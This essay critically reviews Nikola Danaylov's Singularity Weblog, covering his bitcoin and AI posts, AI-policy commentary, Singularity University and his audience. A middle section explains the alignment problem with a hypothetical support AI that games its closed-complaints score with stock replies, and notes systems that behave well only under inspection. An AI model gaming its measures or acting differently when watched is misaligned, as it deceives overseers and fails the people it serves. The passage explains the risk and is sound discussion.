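Two years earlier, he had changed his mind more plainly about Bitcoin. In *Bitcoin: The Financial Singularity is Here* (Danaylov, 2014), he wrote that several months of study had ended his scepticism. Anyone can copy a digital file, so a digital coin needs something to stop its owner from spending it twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts, while Bitcoin uses a shared record that strangers can agree on without trusting one another. Danaylov reasoned that payments without banks would cost almost nothing, which would attract ordinary people with no interest in the politics, and that states would lose control of money and with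 it the ability to tax and keep armies. He thought the currency might fail, but had "no doubt" that the underlying platform would prosper.

Danaylov made a basic mistake when he called bitcoin arguably the most successful currency because one coin cost more than $640. The size of a unit is arbitrary. If bitcoin's inventor had given the name "bitcoin" to a thousandth of a coin, the price would have been about 64 cents and nothing else would have been different. Danaylov also made his main claim untestable by writing that nobody could know whether bitcoin would be good or bad for civilisation, and "That is why it is a singularity". One stray sentence in the post directs readers to a website about bitcoin gambling without explaining why.

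The correction came in January 2022 with *The Problem with NFTs [Video]* (Danaylov, 2022). In a single paragraph, Danaylov promises "a little Mea Culpa retrospective" and then refers readers to a critical video by the YouTube channel Folding Ideas, saying he could not do better himself. (NFTs are tokens that record who owns a digital item.) He deserves credit for raising the matter when he could have ignored the old post, but he did not say which part of his reasoning had failed. It was presumably the part about cheap payments or the withering of the state, rather than the price, since a bitcoin was by then worth many times $640. The 2014 post still has no correction or link to the later one.

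### "The AI Story" and a critic

Three weeks after the keynote, Danaylov posted *Chapter 11: The AI Story* (Danaylov, 2021), part of *ReWriting the Human Story*, a book he was publishing online chapter by chapter. The chapter gives a much more frightening picture of AI. He wrote that people already depended on machines so heavily that switching them off would kill billions, and that there was no reason for AI to stop at the human level. How it then treated us would depend on where it came from. A military AI would probably sort humans into allies and enemies, and a commercial one into customers and products. An open-source AI might see us as parents or friends. He thought the first two were more likely because of who was funding AI.

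Danaylov argued that the danger from AI has the same source as human destructiveness. People tell themselves that they are the pinnacle of evolution, and they use that story to justify killing 73 billion animals and 1.3 trillion aquatic creatures a year. An AI with the same story about itself could use it to justify enslaving or killing us. He wanted both humans and machines to give up stories of supremacy, because "a multiplicity is ethically better than a singularity" and also safer. The earlier manifesto had opposed discriminating between kinds of mind, and he now presented that principle as a way for humans to survive.

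Danaylov did not explain why a plurality would be safer, and he moved from many stories to what seems to be many AIs. Many AIs might be safer because several systems of similar strength could check one another, and one faulty system would not control everything. But several systems can also fight, and competition between them can lead their owners to cut corners. His own "Gigawar" requires at least two sides, as does an AI that divides the world into allies and enemies.

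Mind Matters, which had been covering the series, published *Danaylov: Right on Technology, Wrong on AI* in September 2021. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation best known for promoting intelligent design, publishes the site, which says it bases its AI coverage on "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Caitlin Cory, the institute's communications coordinator, liked Danaylov's view of technology as a tool and a mirror but thought he expected far too much of AI. She argued that AI lacks creativity, understanding and subjective experience and succeeds only at narrow tasks, and she cited the researchers Michael I. Jordan and François Chollet as fellow doubters. She also asked how humanity could get AI's origin story right when it still disagrees about its own, citing scientists who dispute Darwinian evolution.

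The point about narrowness has held up poorly. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that by September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the critic Gary Marcus were arguing over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. Subjective experience matters less than Cory supposed, since a machine can do damage without feeling anything. The comparison with human origins does not work, because engineers keep records of what they build. Her better objection was that dictators with AI are a likelier threat than AI overlords, and she pointed to China's surveillance of the Uyghurs. Danaylov would probably have agreed, since he had warned in the keynote of people enslaved "by other people with machines". No post in the Singularity Weblog index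 appears to be a reply to her.

### Good purposes and bad measures

Neither of them considered what happens when decent people build an AI for a decent purpose and it does something else. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and Danaylov had come across it before. When he interviewed Hawking's co-author Stuart Russell in September 2018, the topics Danaylov listed included aligning human and AI objectives and "the King Midas problem", named after the king who could not eat because he had been granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

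Good intentions can fail at two points. The builders first have to turn their purpose into something a machine can work with, usually a score, and the score may leave out things they care about. Then they have to train the machine, and training only rewards behaviour. A system that has learned to do good work will receive the same rewards as one that has learned to satisfy inspectors, as long as the inspectors miss nothing. Better character in the builders would not remove either problem, but it would help indirectly, because wise builders would test more and release less. They would still have to know that the problem exists, and in 2021 Danaylov told a corporate audience that the people warning about AI had misunderstood the issue.

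In *The Why Is a Discipline* (2026), subtitled "Why a Good Why Is Also Not Enough", Danaylov amends his 2024 conclusion that we need to get our why before we get AI. According to the Singularity Weblog summary, the piece uses Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) to explain the most dangerous kind of AI failure, "systems working as designed, with bad outcomes".

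Suppose a company's support software closes 50 customer complaints a day and solves 45 of them. The number of closed complaints is then a fair measure of solved problems. The company now trains the software to close as many complaints as it can, and the software learns to mark a complaint closed after sending one stock reply. Soon it closes 100 a day but solves only 40. The score has doubled while fewer customers get help, a result nobody wanted. The picture Danaylov chose for the post shows the same problem, with a tight cluster of arrows that missed the bullseye.

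This addresses the first point of failure but not the second. A system that behaves well only under inspection is not working as designed. This second fault may also be more dangerous, because it gives no warning, whereas a company that reads its complaints can discover a bad score and replace it.

### Policy, advice and promotion, 2025 to 2026

Danaylov's recent posts on AI news range from policy argument to advertising, and the policy pieces are the most reliable. In *IASEAI'25 vs. The AI Action Summit* (Danaylov, 2025), he compared two meetings held in Paris in the same fortnight. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI had gathered people such as Russell and the economist Joseph Stiglitz to discuss safety and regulation. At the governments' AI Action Summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance argued for American dominance and light rules. Danaylov wrote that neither side was entirely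 right or wrong, though he plainly sympathized more with the safety meeting. He also repeated Russell's warning that unaligned AI is a greater threat than nuclear weapons, this time without calling it a misunderstanding. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the think tank CSIS, similarly describes summit leaders who preferred to talk about speeding AI up.

*Above the Law* (Socrates, 2025), from that June, is angrier. Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI laws, which Danaylov called a "power grab" by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He wrote that the companies were pushing for it openly, but they lobbied through a trade body called Incompas, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10-year ban on states regulating AI*. He also exaggerated in imagining a future where nobody is responsible for AI's harms, since federal law would have remained. But he was right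 in his main objection, that Congress was offering to remove the states' rules without putting national ones in their place.

The Senate rejected the block by 99 votes to 1. By August the industry was pressing the White House and Congress again, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Socrates added both outcomes to the end of the original essay within days of the order, as he should have done with the bitcoin post.

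That same month Danaylov was much less careful. Jad Tarifi, head of Integral AI, had told him in a December 2024 interview (Danaylov, 2024) that "we now have all the ingredients for AGI". A year later Tarifi returned with a model that the company called AGI-capable. Danaylov ran the interview as "Breaking: Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?" (Danaylov, 2025), called the claim credible and admitted that he could not stop saying "Wow". The evidence in the post is Tarifi's own description of the system. Integral AI announced that its robots had picked up new skills without human supervision, and in the same release described the model as "still in its infancy".

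Danaylov edited the post in July 2026 and its headline no longer has the word "Breaking", but he has added no test results or other later evidence. The quarrel that September over whether AGI had arrived was about OpenAI's model. He might also have pressed Tarifi on safety. Tarifi's system is supposed to choose whatever most increases human freedom, so somebody has to measure freedom and make that measure a target.

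In March 2026, Danaylov's *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude* (Socrates, 2026) told readers to leave OpenAI's chatbot for Anthropic's because of the two companies' values. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and within hours OpenAI had "swooped in" and taken the deal. Danaylov was joining a wider move to Claude, which had already overtaken ChatGPT in US app downloads, according to *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026).

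OpenAI and the Pentagon give different accounts. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the agreement kept the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and its requirement of human oversight over the use of force, according to *Claude vs ChatGPT*, by the software firm Belitsoft. Four days after Danaylov's post, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon official Emil Michael had told a podcast he had feared the software might refuse to work in the middle of a fight. A company's stand on a contract is poor evidence of how its model will behave, though a customer may reasonably choose a supplier by its principles, and Danaylov was at least acting on his own slogan.

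*The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (Danaylov, 2026) is mostly promotion. It presents an interview that Danaylov gave to the philosopher Cadell Last that July, on the occasion of Danaylov's summer lecture course. Last's organisation, Philosophy Portal, was hosting the course, as it announced in *The Technological Singularity as Story*, so Last had an interest in it too. The piece's underlying idea is that the singularity is a story people tell one another and can therefore tell differently.

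He sharpened that idea in August. On the 6th, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading AI developers believed the singularity was arriving. The next day Danaylov published *NOT Logic, BIOLogic* (2026), which contrasts Kurzweil's ladder of progress towards a promised summit with evolution as a branching bush that has no top. He had already doubted in 2010 that evolution would ever reach an ultimate point. But he had ended the manifesto with a battle cry borrowed from Marx, whom the new essay mocks at the start for thinking he knew the future.

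## The blog among transhumanist and futurist sites

When Danaylov began blogging in October 2009, people curious about the singularity already had plenty to read. Singularity Hub, a news site, reported 250,000 page views for that December, when he was thanking his first subscribers. The table compares his blog with seven sites its early readers probably knew.

| Site | Who ran it | What it published | View of AI risk | What became of it |
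|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Weblog | Danaylov | Essays, interviews and other people's films | No fixed line | Still independent and publishing |
| Singularity Hub | Keith Kleiner | News on robots, genetics, longevity and AI | Mostly hopeful | Singularity University bought it in 2012 |
| KurzweilAI | Ray Kurzweil | Short science news, plus essays | Hopeful, with some essays by critics | Now the Kurzweil Library, largely an archive |
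| h+ Magazine | Humanity+, a transhumanist membership group | Features and interviews, first edited by R.U. Sirius | Mixed, mostly hopeful | Faded in the later 2010s |
| Accelerating Future | Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute | Opinion | Very worried | Went quiet in the 2010s |
| Sentient Developments | George Dvorsky, a Canadian bioethicist | Essays on transhumanism, animals and alien life | Worried, among many other subjects | Went quiet after Dvorsky became a journalist at io9 and Gizmodo |
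| The Speculist | Phil Bowermaster and Stephen Gordon | Commentary and a podcast, FastForward Radio | Hopeful | Went quiet, and the pair started another show |
| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) | A think tank that Nick Bostrom and James Hughes founded in 2004 | Essays by its fellows and reposts | Divided, and more interested in rights and inequality | Still a think tank, with an academic journal |

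The three other blogs written by one or two people are all inactive. Danaylov might also have left independent blogging, or never started. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Danaylov (2015) recalled that Singularity Hub never called him back about becoming a staff writer. He compared not getting the job to winning the lottery, because as a staff writer he would not have realized that he could blog on his own.

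Danaylov ran interviews and almost no news, which probably helped the blog last. KurzweilAI's *Breaking news* (2012) page for 19 December summarized stories about a possible planet 12 light years away and power sources for stretchable electronics. A site has to replace such items every day, and few people look for them a year later. An interview about whether minds can run on computers goes out of date more slowly.

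### Singularity University buys its neighbours

In late 2012, Kurzweil and Diamandis's Singularity University bought two of the best-known names in the field within about three weeks. On 14 November, Singularity University (2012) announced it was acquiring Singularity Hub. Kleiner stayed on as executive editor, became the university's vice president of media and promised to keep the coverage balanced and critical. Diamandis welcomed the site as an alternative to a press he found relentlessly negative. The Hub already had ties to the university, as Diamandis had listed Kleiner among a dozen associate founders when he announced the university's launch in HuffPost (2009).

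Singularity University also bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, from the Singularity Institute, the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute agreed to change its name to reduce confusion and put most of the money into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", researchers who would try to make advanced AI safe. A business with a hopeful message was taking over the public event of the people most worried about AI, who were withdrawing into research. In 2019 Singularity University also bought Futurism, another news site, and sold it two years later.

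Danaylov's blog changed little, but it became more unusual because he kept interviewing people from both camps after one camp came to run the main news site and the main conference. Anissimov's blog had a clearer position on AI risk than Danaylov's ever did, and a reader who wanted a consistent case for worrying about AI would have done better there or on LessWrong.

The sites also promoted one another. Anissimov and Dvorsky were early guests on Danaylov's podcast, and The Speculist's hosts interviewed him in 2012. On its *Nikola Danaylov* page, the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, credits him with 15 posts on its blog, ranging from the transhumanist manifesto to his 2025 attack on the plan to block state AI laws. Another transhumanist site, transhumanity.net, also carried his posts. Danaylov in turn let other bloggers and podcasters post on his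 site. When people were surprised that he let them "steal" his audience, he answered that he believed in the mission more than in his own organisation.

All this brought him readers, but it is weak evidence of his standing outside transhumanist and futurist circles, because reposting an article takes almost no effort and many of these people were one another's guests.

### From scholarship student to critic

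Danaylov had used the same circle to get into Singularity University. Danaylov (2012) explained in *Top 5 Tips for Applying to Singularity University* that his strategy was to interview as many well-known singularitarians as possible and then ask the three he was friendliest with for letters of reference. He still had to apply three times. The third application put him on the waiting list, and less than 36 hours before the programme began he was offered the place of someone who had not shown up, on a full scholarship.

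He was open about all of this, but some of the early interviews also served as groundwork for an application, which gave him a reason to be gentle with guests who might write him a reference.

His reports from the time are glowing. *Don't Accept Me to Singularity University* (Danaylov, 2011) calls it a "phenomenal institution" and gives ten joking reasons to turn him down, including that he could not pay. *Singularity University Day 1* (Socrates, 2011), written after two days on the campus at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes shaking hands with Kurzweil and Diamandis and ends with "SU, SU, SU, 10^9+! Give me more!!!" The number refers to the university's aim of improving a billion lives. The following January he still counted those ten weeks among the most inspiring of his life, but he told applicants that the university was "really just a tool" and that nobody should wait for its permission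 to change the world.

By November 2015 Danaylov had turned against Singularity University. He criticised it in a talk at a meetup it had organised in the Netherlands, and published the text and videos on the blog. He first objected to the name, because the organisation was not a university and one of its leading figures, Salim Ismail, often said that it was not really about the singularity either. Danaylov compared this to chocolate fudge that contains neither chocolate nor fudge. Although the name was misleading, the stated mission was not. At the launch in 2009, Diamandis had promised to train leaders to apply fast-improving technologies to humanity's "grand challenges", which does not require a course on superhuman machines.

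Danaylov's main criticism of Singularity University was about money. He summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance", mocking Diamandis's book *Abundance*. He said the university had hundreds of recorded lectures but kept them from the public because some of its teachers feared that nobody would then pay to attend. MIT, Stanford and Harvard faced the same risk and published many of their courses free. He also said Singularity University's price for an event had risen from about $100,000 to between $250,000 and $500,000.

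Danaylov then measured the university against its own goal of helping a billion people within ten years. If the number helped doubles every year and reaches a billion in year ten, it should be 125 million in year seven and 250 million in year eight. He gave that range and said the university was nowhere near it. He did not estimate the true number, but said he could not find a single grand challenge on which the university had made a measurable difference.

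Danaylov's other objections concerned control. Singularity University took a 5% stake in companies that started there, so it favoured ideas that could become companies, and he pointed out that neither Wikipedia nor the World Wide Web would have qualified. Local chapters relied on volunteers, but only graduates of its programmes could lead them, and headquarters had to approve speakers. He likened this to the Catholic Church, where the work happens at the edges and the centre gets the money and credit. He ended by guessing that the founders were preparing to sell the organisation, most likely to Google, though he called this guess "totally outlandish".

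The charge about the lectures is the strongest, because the university's decision contradicted what it taught and would have been cheap to reverse. He went too far when he said the university gave people without money "no help whatsoever". He had attended free himself, and Singularity University's *SU names GSP-09 students* (2009) records full or partial scholarships for 25 of the first 40 students.

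### The replies, and what happened next

About a day and a half after the post appeared, Rob Nail, the university's president, called Danaylov. Nail told him that some of his points were good and some were bad, but did not say which. They agreed that somebody would explain his mistakes, and Danaylov asked readers to stay tuned. He last edited the post in November 2018, and it still has no further answer from the university.

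A reader, Ken Austin (2015), gave a fuller defence in a comment on the blog of the P2P Foundation, a group that promotes sharing and open collaboration. The foundation and the IEET had both republished the attack. Austin agreed that the university used scarcity to sell abundance but called this an ancient sales technique. He argued that people distrust what is free, and that an organisation that wants to change the economy still has to operate in the present one, just as a builder uses the materials at hand. This is a good answer to the complaint that Singularity University charged money, but a weaker defence of restricting access to recordings, since other institutions in the same economy were giving theirs away.

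Danaylov returned to the subject in January 2018, after Singularity University had adopted the slogan "Be Exponential". In *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential* (Socrates, 2018), he pointed out that the Black Death was exponential too, that al-Qaeda was innovative and that ISIS was disruptive. Here he applied his "technology is not enough" argument to a specific organisation. He also asked whether its change from a non-profit to a for-profit company had served the original purpose or the people in charge.

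A month later *Bloomberg Businessweek* published a long investigation into the organisation. Nail (2018) responded in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* that many of the accusations dated from the earlier non-profit. He denied that Google's funding cut had caused 14 job losses, and said outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant. In November 2019 Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reported that Nail was leaving and that about 60 people would lose their jobs. By then the company had faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Its flagship summer programme, once free to students, had become a $30,000 course.

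Danaylov deserves some credit for this, but less than the timing suggests. He had seen a gap between the message and the business that widened when the free programme became an expensive one. The allegations about people's conduct came from reporters, not from his talk. He also seems to have been wrong about the buyer. Google ended its support for the flagship programme in 2017, and the lead investor since 2016 has been WestRiver Group, an investment firm, according to *Aaron Vaccaro*, Singularity University's profile of its current president.

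The organisation has survived as a seller of executive courses. In August 2025 Singularity University (2025) began offering "previously exclusive content" online, from $449 a course. This partly met Danaylov's request of ten years earlier, but the content was not free. In the same announcement, the organisation said it had inspired over 200,000 leaders, or about 0.02% of a billion people. Those leaders may have helped others, but nobody has published a count of how many.

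### How many people noticed the blog

The largest claims for Danaylov's audience come from the Lifeboat Foundation's unsigned, undated biography, *Nikola Danaylov, M.A.* It describes Singularity Weblog as "the biggest independent blog on related topics" and the podcast as the first and most popular in its niche, with over five million views on iTunes and YouTube. People usually supply such biographies themselves, and this one reads like promotion.

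The biography's figure of five million views is believable. Danaylov claimed four million in August 2016, when he had made 200 episodes, so the biography is presumably later and the average is no more than 25,000 views per episode. That is a respectable audience for long conversations with philosophers and computer scientists, although one regular listener could account for 200 views.

"Biggest independent blog" is harder to judge. The word "independent" rules out Singularity Hub and the IEET, and most of the personal blogs that once competed with Danaylov's have stopped. The claim could well be true among sites devoted mainly to the singularity, partly because so few are left. It is almost certainly false if "related topics" includes general blogs that often discuss AI, such as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Astral Codex Ten*. According to Singularity Weblog's home page, which has a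 copyright line running to 2025, its newsletter has over 4,000 subscribers. That is a small number after sixteen years, even though a newsletter reaches only the most committed readers.

The same biography says that broadcasters including the BBC, MTV, Arte and Channel NewsAsia have featured Danaylov's interviews, as have *The Telegraph* and several large blogs. It gives no programmes or dates, so the extent of the coverage is unclear, and it lists no citations in books or academic papers. One television appearance is easy to confirm because Danaylov posted the recording. In July 2016, he and the science journalist John Rennie briefly debated whether the singularity was near on the Turkish channel TRT World.

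The biography also quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who called him the "Larry King of the Singularity", a phrase the site now uses to sell his speeches. Yampolskiy knew the field well but had also been a guest on the show.

The best outside coverage came from *WIRED* in June 2018. Joi Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab, had interviewed Danaylov about his manifesto a couple of weeks earlier. Danaylov (2018) reported in *Transhumanist Manifesto Inspires WIRED Article on Transhumanism* that Ito told him the conversation had inspired the article. Ito's long article, *The Responsibility of Immortality* (Ito, 2018), devotes two paragraphs to Danaylov and more space to the psychologist Timothy Leary and the geneticist George Church.

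Ito called Danaylov a philosopher and liked that his manifesto demanded respect for all sentient beings, but found its closing slogan about having "only biology to lose" a little scary. When Ito pressed him, Danaylov replied that he had written the manifesto a while ago and that his position had become more subtle.
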